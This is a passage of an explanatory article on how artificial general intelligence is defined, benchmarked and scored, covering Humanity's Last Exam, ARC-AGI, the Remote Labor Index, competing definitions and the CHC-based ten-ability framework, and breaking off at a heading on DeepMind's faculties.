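# Measuring artificial general intelligence: how joint frameworks and benchmarks are built, scored and contested

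## What measuring general intelligence in machines involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. This mattered little while no machine came close, but in September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. That month Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines met some older definitions several years ago but still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential. Several groups of researchers, some spread over dozens or hundreds of institutions, have tried to replace such disputes with a test.

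Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls emailing friends around 2002 for a less provocative title than "Real AI" for a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin, and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, who knew nothing of Gubrud's paper. (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, puts the date at 2001.) Goertzel felt that the phrase "lacked a certain pizazz", according to MIRI's *Ben Goertzel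 on AGI as a Field* (2013), but it became the book's title. Goertzel also had a doubt about the word "general", because no real system will ever be totally general. A test can therefore at best measure how general a system is over a range of tasks that someone has to choose.

### Benchmarks and frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised one called Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample ecology question about a sesamoid, a paired oval bone that hummingbirds have embedded in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches. The system must give the number of paired tendons this bone supports. A second AI model compares that number with the answer on file, and the system gets the point only if they match. The public exam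 has 2,500 questions, and a system's accuracy is the share it gets right.

A framework specifies what to test and how, and may not include fixed questions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework as neither a dataset nor an automatic evaluation. One of its specifications, Set Recall, is worth one point out of a hundred. The tester shows the system 10 to 20 words, and the system then goes through "48 hours' worth of experiences". In a new session, with internet search and other external tools disabled, the tester asks for the words. Recall (the share of the original words that the system names) and precision (the share of the named words that were in the set) should both reach 90%. A system that saw 20 words and names 18 of them plus one wrong word passes, with 90% recall and 95% precision. If it names three wrong words instead of one, its precision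 drops to 86% and it fails.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately supply no word list and let the tester decide how much text or video amounts to 48 hours for a machine. Anyone can pick fresh words, so a developer can't train on the answers, and a tester can always switch to the best materials available at the time. But results are harder to compare, because two testers with different words and different filler may reach different conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people will issue their own estimates of the total.

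### From an ability to a score

Unlike height, reasoning cannot be measured directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. One way to check construct validity is to see whether scores on several benchmarks of mathematical reasoning broadly agree with one another, and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities.

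Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark can lose validity if the task represents the phenomenon poorly or the metric scores the task poorly. In GSM8K, the word problems may not require much reasoning, or the exact-match rule may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

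Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer can reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes train on material very similar or identical to the tests, and they recommend rewording the questions to check whether the score drops. A held-out test set gives stronger protection because its makers keep the questions from the public and from developers. Phan and colleagues keep a private set in addition to their 2,500 public questions, so that they can detect unusually good results on the public questions by comparing a model's scores on the two sets.

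A human baseline is the performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. It lets a tester report a score of 14 words out of 20 as, for example, "better than 70% of adults". The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, its memory and what it sees. If the harness in a Set Recall test lets the model save the word list to a file, the model will pass by reading the file, and the test will measure its ability to use files rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test whole systems, built-in tools included, because developers often don't disclose where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. They concede the awkward consequence that a system can count as more intelligent because it has been given a tool, which is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

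Saturation is the point at which top scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates systems. MMLU, an older exam across many academic subjects, got there when leading models passed 90%, and this is why Phan and colleagues set out to write a harder one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a formula. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, and compute exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when noise could easily explain the gap and near 0 when it could not. Say the best model scores 92%, the fifth 90%, and the benchmark has 10,000 questions. The formula then puts the uncertainty at about 4 points, R at about 0.5 and the index at 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Had the fifth model scored 80%, the index would be 0.002. (Top models can also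 bunch together at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.)

By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed saturation, but that count depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. With the full 10,000, the two-point gap in the example would be about five times the uncertainty, and the index would be practically zero. When they reran the analysis with full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, with most of the others moving to a neighbouring band. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of saturated benchmarks.

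### Why one hard exam does not show generality

Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, mostly at graduate level or beyond, but Phan and colleagues warn that high accuracy on it "would not alone suggest" AGI. They admit only questions with a short, checkable answer and prohibit open-ended ones, so the exam leaves out most everyday mental tasks, such as learning an unfamiliar game or remembering what a colleague asked for earlier in the week. They also kept only questions that leading models failed. Contributors logged over 70,000 attempts, and only roughly 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The resulting exam is useful for tracking progress, but it reflects what the models of the time got wrong rather than the full range of general intelligence.

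A person's result on one exam is usually a safe guide to their other abilities. Someone who has learned detailed anatomy can presumably also remember a shopping list for a few days. Machines don't follow this pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Musser describes level and generality as separate dimensions, with the pocket calculator as the extreme case, superhuman but narrow. Strengths can also hide gaps. A model with no lasting memory can seem to have one if its users paste a project's whole history into every session, but this stops working when the project runs to days or weeks of material.

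However, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a system that learns to predict the next word has to learn so much about the world that the range of things it can do becomes open-ended. If he is right, one sufficiently broad skill would be decent evidence of many others. But GPT-5 was fluent and still scored zero on long-term memory storage, and testers can find such gaps only by examining abilities one at a time.

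### The steps of a measurement

Burnell and colleagues describe three stages in measuring a machine's general intelligence: assessing the system, collecting human baselines, and building a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. A more detailed breakdown has eight steps.

1. Define the target. For Hendrycks and colleagues it is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Someone who defines AGI by profits needs a different test altogether.
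2. Divide the target into abilities that a tester can examine separately. Hendrycks's group and Burnell's group both arrive at ten, though not the same ten.
3. Write questions or task specifications for each ability, in several formats, so that a system's knack for multiple choice doesn't pass for reasoning.
4. Test people on the same tasks.
5. Score the answers, and decide whether results on different abilities should add up to one number.
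6. Fix the conditions: tools, memory, instructions, time. In practice this comes before anyone tests people, who should work under the same conditions as the machine.
7. Verify. Someone other than the developer audits both the tasks and the results.
8. Report the result with its uncertainty. Generative models are partly random, and the same system can finish a long task on one run and fail it on the next.

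Published benchmarks often lack human baselines and statistical tests. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but reviewer error could not plausibly turn 16% into a majority.

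### Who builds the tests, and why together

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 with static reasoning puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), which is close to the opposite of setting graduate-level questions. The third version replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments, where a system has to explore and work out the goal for itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits 17 developers by name with designing and implementing these environments.

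| Project | Who runs it | Institutions | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Definition of AGI (2025) | Hendrycks and colleagues, 33 authors | 30 listed affiliations | A framework: ten abilities, task specifications and a total from 0 to 100% |
| Cognitive framework (2026) | Burnell and colleagues, 13 authors | Google DeepMind, with outside test writers | A framework: ten faculties, a test protocol and a profile for each system |
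| ARC-AGI series (since 2019) | ARC Prize Foundation | One foundation, with outside developers | Benchmarks: puzzles, then interactive environments |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Two organisers, with contributors from over 500 institutions | A benchmark: 2,500 public questions and a private set |

*A Definition of AGI* and *Humanity's Last Exam* are both multi-institution efforts. Thirty-three people put their names to the first, which is a definition. For the second, nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries supplied questions and two organisations ran the selection. Despite their long author lists, the two are not fully independent, because Hendrycks, Phan, Mantas Mazeika and Adam Khoja, all of the Center for AI Safety, worked on both. DeepMind's framework comes from a single laboratory, which invites outside help. Google's *Measuring progress toward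 AGI* announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, for tests of the five faculties where good tests are scarcest: learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition. ARC-AGI likewise combines one central foundation with outside developers.

The most obvious reason to collaborate is that the work requires a wide range of expertise. The sample questions in Phan and colleagues' paper cover subjects from category theory to the medieval pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew, and hardly any laboratory employs people who could write and check both. A framework needs a different mix, and Hendrycks's co-authors include machine-learning researchers and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in human intelligence testing.

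Credibility is another reason to work jointly. A company that grades its own models has an interest in the result, and Burnell and colleagues, who work at such a company, want an independent third party to audit the tests. A definition also gains credibility when its signatories include both Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for language models, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Having many contributors doesn't remove conflicts of interest, though. Akhtar and colleagues, who come from more than twenty institutions, disclose that some members had contributed to models or reported evaluations that the study analysed.

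Collecting benchmark questions also costs money. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, equivalent to $200 per public question, and co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted. Employing a thousand specialists on salary would have cost far more.

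## Choosing a definition that a test can settle

A hypothetical system called Factotum does most paid jobs without supervision, and does them better than the people who now hold them. Its developers trained it on millions of worked examples of each job. It retains nothing between sessions, so its harness pastes in notes about earlier work. It plays an unfamiliar game badly until its developers train it on examples of that game too.

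Factotum is an AGI under some definitions but not others. Researchers disagree over whether to measure paid work or mental ability, whether to measure present skill or speed of learning, and whether to compare machines with people or with a universal standard. Some would rather not set a threshold for AGI at all.

### Paid work or mental ability

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Factotum meets this definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who reviewed nine definitions of AGI for Google DeepMind in *Position*, like that this one concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it, and that economic value offers a way to measure performance. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A system may also be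 kept from doing a job it is capable of, for legal or social reasons. Morris and colleagues would therefore have testers measure what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

The charter's wording leaves a tester with a lot to decide. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs or to the money paid for them. It isn't clear whether plumbing counts. (Morris and colleagues suspect not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.)

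*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) partially tests the charter's definition. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects fall into 23 categories of work, with examples from architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours and cost over $10,000. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and trained human evaluators judge whether its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work passes.

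Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but an agent could tick every item and still hand in a design that fell below professional standards. Overall judgements are more subjective, though the evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. They kept 230 of the projects private to limit contamination.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, the best rate was about six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) lists 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the rise may be due to the stronger supporting software (the harness) that the newer models ran with.

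The automation rate gives a cheap project the same weight as a $10,000 one. The mean price, $633, is more than three times the median, so an agent could complete most of the projects and still earn well under half of the money. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report dollars earned, out of a possible $143,991. A tester applying the charter would have to choose between the two measures before seeing the results.

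Even a perfect score would not show that a system met the charter's definition. The index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but they find its tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions. A low score is more informative, because a system that fails five out of six freelance projects does not outperform people at most remote work.

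Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by cognitive ability instead of economic output. They count a system as AGI once its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least those of a well-educated adult. This requires much less specialist knowledge than the charter's definition, because no single adult could do all the jobs in an economy, from surgeon to tax lawyer to animator. It is stricter in other ways, because a system must score 100% across ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of the total. However much money Factotum makes, it cannot score more than 90%, because it gets nothing for storing long-term memories.

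Hendrycks, Mazeika and several of their colleagues worked on both papers, and they deliberately keep the two measurements separate. In 2025 GPT-5 scored 57% on the cognitive test, while no agent in the first round of the Remote Labor Index scored more than 2.5%. Both results can be right, because a system may have over half of an educated adult's basic abilities and still, like most educated adults, be almost unable to finish a commissioned animation.

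### Present skill or speed of learning

Factotum's developers gave it each of its skills by collecting enough examples. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that this kind of success is little evidence of intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can always raise the score with more training data or built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice.

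If two systems start with the same knowledge and spend an hour on the same new game, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent. Many ten-year-olds would beat Factotum on this test.

To apply this definition, a tester has to control what test takers know beforehand. Chollet proposes allowing only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to be born with. It consists of knowing that objects persist and move as wholes, knowing that some things pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and simple geometry. He excludes words, arrows and chess because some test takers will have had more practice with them. The tester also has to choose tasks where practice alone is not enough. Chollet assigns a task a generalisation difficulty of 0 if the simplest strategy that succeeds during practice also succeeds in the test, and the value approaches 1 as the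 strategy has to change more.

A benchmark made of abstract puzzles may, however, measure only skill at abstract puzzles. Defenders of ARC-AGI reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for ordinary people, so a machine that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. This is a good argument for taking failures seriously, but a much weaker one for treating success as evidence of general intelligence, because a system could learn to solve these puzzles and still be slow to learn bookkeeping.

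### Human problems or all possible problems

Hendrycks and Chollet both compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a rat and an unfamiliar kind of machine. They distilled some 70 informal definitions into the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a dollar if it is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent will eventually notice if they are biased and change its guess.

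Their formula adds up the agent's success over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
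- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore gains far more from collecting half of the reward in the first than from collecting all of it in the second. The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The weights ensure that an agent that habitually expects the simple pattern comes out ahead on average.

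The formula also gives narrow systems low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do very well in one fairly complex environment but fail to exploit even trivial patterns in others. It would score below a crude program that just remembers which action has brought the highest reward after each observation.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general way to find K. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty with K to the halting problem. To be sure of having the shortest program for something, a tester would need to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all.

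Legg and Hutter accept this because they set out to define intelligence and left the test for later. They compare testing intelligence to testing randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but people still learn something by checking for many. Similarly, a tester could generate random programs as environments, run the agent in each, and weight each score by the program's length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and develops a version meant to be usable.

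An approximation would still depend on the reference computer. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so changing the language changes the weights and can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the reference computer is simple, but they admit they have no elegant solution. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, considers the problem much more serious, because the right choice of reference computer can make any software agent score as optimal.

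Chollet objects to the universal standard itself. People are good at finding short routes between a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Human intelligence is limited in the same way as physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and play basketball, but could not survive on Venus. Any general ability covers only some range of tasks, and the range that people care about and know how to assess is the human one.

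Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would do well on their measure, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. This makes it a poor test of AGI in the usual sense. A machine might beat people on Υ yet be unable to follow a conversation, and the formula has no threshold for AGI. However, choosing the human range does not make the mathematics easier, because Chollet's generalisation difficulty also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no one can compute exactly. His approach is testable because people can recognise a suitable puzzle without computing anything.

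Bennett thinks both approaches are wrong to treat intelligence as a property of software. The same program may succeed on one machine but not another, or satisfy one user but not another, so a tester should assess the program, its hardware and its surroundings together. Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to plan useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance exploring against acting on what it already knows, and Factotum does not meet this standard.

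Bennett's definition also covers how much data and energy a system needs to adapt. Legg and Hutter reward learning quickly from data but deliberately leave out computing resources, because they see computational efficiency as something that matters to engineers but isn't part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

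The artificial scientist is probably the hardest of these definitions to turn into a test. Bennett counts one system as more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, and more. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. Factotum can prepare accounts that a chemist couldn't, but the chemist can learn a new game that Factotum can't, so neither is more adaptable than the other. Bennett doesn't supply a list of tasks that would settle such cases.

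### A line or a ladder

Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, would replace the single threshold with a series of levels, like the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The scheme rates generality separately, as either narrow or general.

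AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow and Superhuman. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as general but only Emerging, because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at most other things. They think Competent AGI best matches what many earlier writers meant by AGI, whereas the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to the Exceptional level.

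The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a tester would compare a system's English essays only with those of adults who are fluent in English. This requirement is demanding at the upper levels, because a sample of even 50 skilled adults is too small to show where the top one percent begins.

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 (people do everything) to 5 (the AI acts as an independent agent), with tool, consultant, collaborator and expert in between. The scale describes how people choose to use a system. If Factotum's owners made it ask permission before every step, its autonomy level would fall but its performance level would not. Someone could then argue that Factotum was no longer an AGI under the charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

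Morris and colleagues give much less detail on generality, dividing systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it. The two-way split matters for Factotum because Morris and colleagues describe general systems as able to learn new skills, which Factotum cannot do without its developers. However, they leave open whether a task that tests this ability is compulsory. They also decline to say what percentage of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%.

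For these reasons they propose no benchmark, but they do describe what one should look like. It should be a broad collection of tasks that people value, including open-ended ones, with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks over time. Rejecting a claim that a system has reached a level would be easier than confirming it, because a tester only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To confirm the claim, the tester must keep looking until the remaining failures are too odd to matter.

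### Whether AGI should be the target

Some critics think this effort is misdirected. According to Bennett, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has questioned whether the term AGI still means anything, and expects long-term scientific investigation, rather than argument in the media, to settle the debate. Others argue that no amount of investigation will produce a single definition, because intelligence is value-laden. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) summarises their view that people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities, and which futures, are worth building towards. Someone who mainly wants cheaper services will see Factotum as a finished product, while someone who wants new science will see it as barely a start. If both groups pursue "AGI" as their common goal, whoever writes the definition will have chosen between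 those aims for them.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly questions Levels of AGI, which it places among accounts that start from "seemingly neutral goals" such as a shared language for comparing systems. Chollet, who builds tests, partly agrees with this criticism. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* calls the pursuit of general intelligence in an absolute sense conceptually unsound, because researchers must first choose a range of tasks, and the value of any range is subjective.

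Those who measure AGI mostly reply that vagueness also causes problems. Burnell and colleagues argue that without empirical grounding, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to design effective rules. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI has become a "constantly moving goalpost" because critics raise the requirements each time a machine masters something. Morris and colleagues come closest to meeting the objection about values. They want people from many organisations and disciplines to choose benchmark tasks that reflect social and artistic value as well as economic value.

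These are good reasons to measure, but they aren't reasons for everyone to pursue the same goal. A government can want to know how well machines remember, reason and learn without wanting anyone to build a machine that does all three. So the critics' argument is stronger against AGI as a goal than against the tests. But it does apply to any test that combines its results into one verdict, because someone had to decide which abilities count.

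### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones takes the disagreement as given and grades definitions on whether they could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. There are five scored criteria, each marked low, partial or high:

- Testability: independent testers could reproduce the result, and a system could fail.
- Generality: the definition fixes a broad range of domains in advance, or requires success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system.
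- Autonomy: it states clearly whether the system must act on its own. Either answer earns a high mark.
- Comparison: it specifies the standard, such as which people and at which tasks.
- Stability: results remain comparable over time, even after someone revises the rules.

A sixth criterion, governance, gets a written audit instead of a mark. The audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules.

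| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Well-educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
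| No single definition | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

The first row is a composite of popular claims, and it scores poorly because anyone making such a claim can choose the tasks afterwards. OpenAI's charter gets only partial credit on autonomy, despite the words "highly autonomous", because it gives no checkable condition. Aguilera Briones did not score universal intelligence or the artificial scientist.

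One of the high marks Aguilera Briones gives for testability, to the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, looks too generous. Under Aguilera Briones's own rules, a definition earns only partial credit if it leaves open a detail that could change the verdict. The framework specifies tasks rather than fixed questions, and testers may add whatever evaluations are best at the time. Aguilera Briones justifies the high mark by noting that the framework draws on standardised tests for people, but those tests have fixed questions and instructions, which the framework lacks.

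Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned all the marks, and nobody has yet checked whether other raters would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and offers the marks as a demonstration of the method. The reasons for the marks are more useful than the marks, especially in the governance audit. OpenAI wrote its own definition and has financial reasons both to announce AGI and to delay announcing it. Its charter names no one to certify AGI, although commercial rights in its contract with Microsoft came to depend on AGI's arrival. For the definition based on a well-educated adult, Aguilera Briones found no documented financial stake in the verdict, but the people who wrote the test also graded the systems.

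The marks apply only to settling public claims. A forecaster may prefer a definition that follows a measurable trend, such as the Remote Labor Index, even if the definition's boundaries are rough. A regulator who wants early warning of dangerous systems can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a contract dispute.

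## Dividing general intelligence into abilities that can be tested

Comparing a machine with a well-educated adult requires a list of the adult's mental abilities. Different people would write different lists, and these would not settle whether memory, for example, is one ability or five. Psychologists have worked on this problem for over a century, mainly by studying which test scores correlate.

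### Factor analysis and the layers of human ability

Suppose a school gives its pupils two verbal tests, vocabulary and reading, and two spatial tests, mental rotation (turning shapes around in the head) and mazes. Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, especially the other test of the same kind. The correlation (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one) is 0.6 between tests of the same kind and 0.2 between any verbal test and any spatial one.

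Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for such a pattern. Principal component analysis, a close relative that is easier to follow, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation among pupils. In this school, that is the sum of the four scores, once they are all on the same scale, and it captures 50% of the variation. Subtracting the spatial scores from the verbal ones captures another 30%. A common rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps a factor if it captures more than an average test's share of the variation, which is 25% with four tests. The school therefore has two factors, one for doing well in general and one that separates verbal pupils from spatial ones.

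In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain it. The pattern has held up across many tests and populations, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such correlations also arise without a single general ability, if each test draws on many small, unrelated mental processes. If there were 100 such processes and each test used a random 50, any two tests would share about 25, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5.

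Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three layers. The top layer is general intelligence, or g. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned). The bottom layer divides each broad ability into several narrow ones, such as induction, which is part of fluid reasoning. John Carroll published a three-layer hierarchy in 1993 after surveying factor-analytic studies, and Kevin McGrew merged it in 1997 with a related theory by Raymond Cattell and John Horn.

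Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and note that almost all the major tests clinicians give to individuals now follow its design. This is weaker support than it seems, because tests designed around a theory tend to produce data that fit it. Critics complain that CHC explains little, makes no predictions that a study could refute, and depends too much on one set of tests, the Woodcock-Johnson. *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), by the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, discusses empirical, clinical and policy problems. CHC also merges two theories that disagree about g, which Carroll put at the top and Horn rejected. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to this debate without entering it, although it bears on their work because they build their test from the layers below g.

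### Ten abilities drawn from CHC theory

*A Definition of AGI* adapts CHC's broad abilities into ten, each with narrower abilities and sample tasks:

- General knowledge covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One question asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.
- Reading and writing runs from recognising letters to writing clear paragraphs.
- Mathematics runs from arithmetic to calculus.
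- On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that habit alone can't solve. In one task the system sorts cards by a rule that it must infer from feedback, and the rule then changes without warning.
- Working memory means holding and changing information in active attention, for example to say whether two sequences of five tones are the same.
- Long-term memory storage means retaining recent experiences.
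- Long-term memory retrieval means using stored knowledge fluently and accurately. The system has to list many uses for a pencil, and must not invent a strategy when someone asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened.
- Visual processing covers interpreting, reasoning about and producing images. One task asks which flat pattern can't fold into a cube.
- Auditory processing covers speech, rhythm and music. One question asks whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme.
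- Speed covers simple tasks against the clock, such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide these abilities further. For example, they split the ten points for long-term memory storage among three narrow abilities and nine kinds of task.

| Narrow ability | Kind of task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | Linking sights, sounds and words | 2 | See several faces with names, and later name each face or recognise that it is new |
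| Associative memory | Following a user's preferences | 1 | Learn to sign formal emails "Best" and emails to the user's partner "Love", and later do so without a reminder |
| Associative memory | Remembering procedures | 1 | Learn an arbitrary cipher, and later use it on hearing its name |
| Meaningful memory | Recalling stories | 1 | Read a new 3,000-word story, and later explain its plot and the characters' motives |
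| Meaningful memory | Recalling films | 1 | Watch a film, and later answer questions about its plot |
| Meaningful memory | Recalling events in context | 1 | Say whether the user mentioned one topic before or after another |
| Verbatim memory | Recalling short sequences | 1 | Repeat a limerick or phone number exactly |
| Verbatim memory | Recalling sets | 1 | Name the words in a list, in any order |
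| Verbatim memory | Recalling designs | 1 | Redraw a labelled circuit diagram |

Most of these tasks use the same procedure as Set Recall, with 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences between learning and recall. Recall takes place in a new session because a system could otherwise answer from working memory. The preference tasks also check whether new facts replace old ones. For example, a user says that they now weigh 160 pounds rather than 155, and a week later asks for their body mass index. Testing these abilities separately matters most when a system has only some of them. A system that saves written notes might repeat a phone number perfectly but be unable to recognise a voice.

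Some of the tasks differ greatly from the human tests behind CHC. To show visual working memory, a system may have to edit a photograph to remove a dock and one of the birds. Another three points are for producing images and short videos, such as one of somebody typing. The framework's standard is a well-educated adult, who can't do either of these unaided. People don't take tests like these, so a century of research on human scores gives no evidence that the tasks measure the abilities Hendrycks and colleagues assign them to.

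### DeepMind's ten faculties

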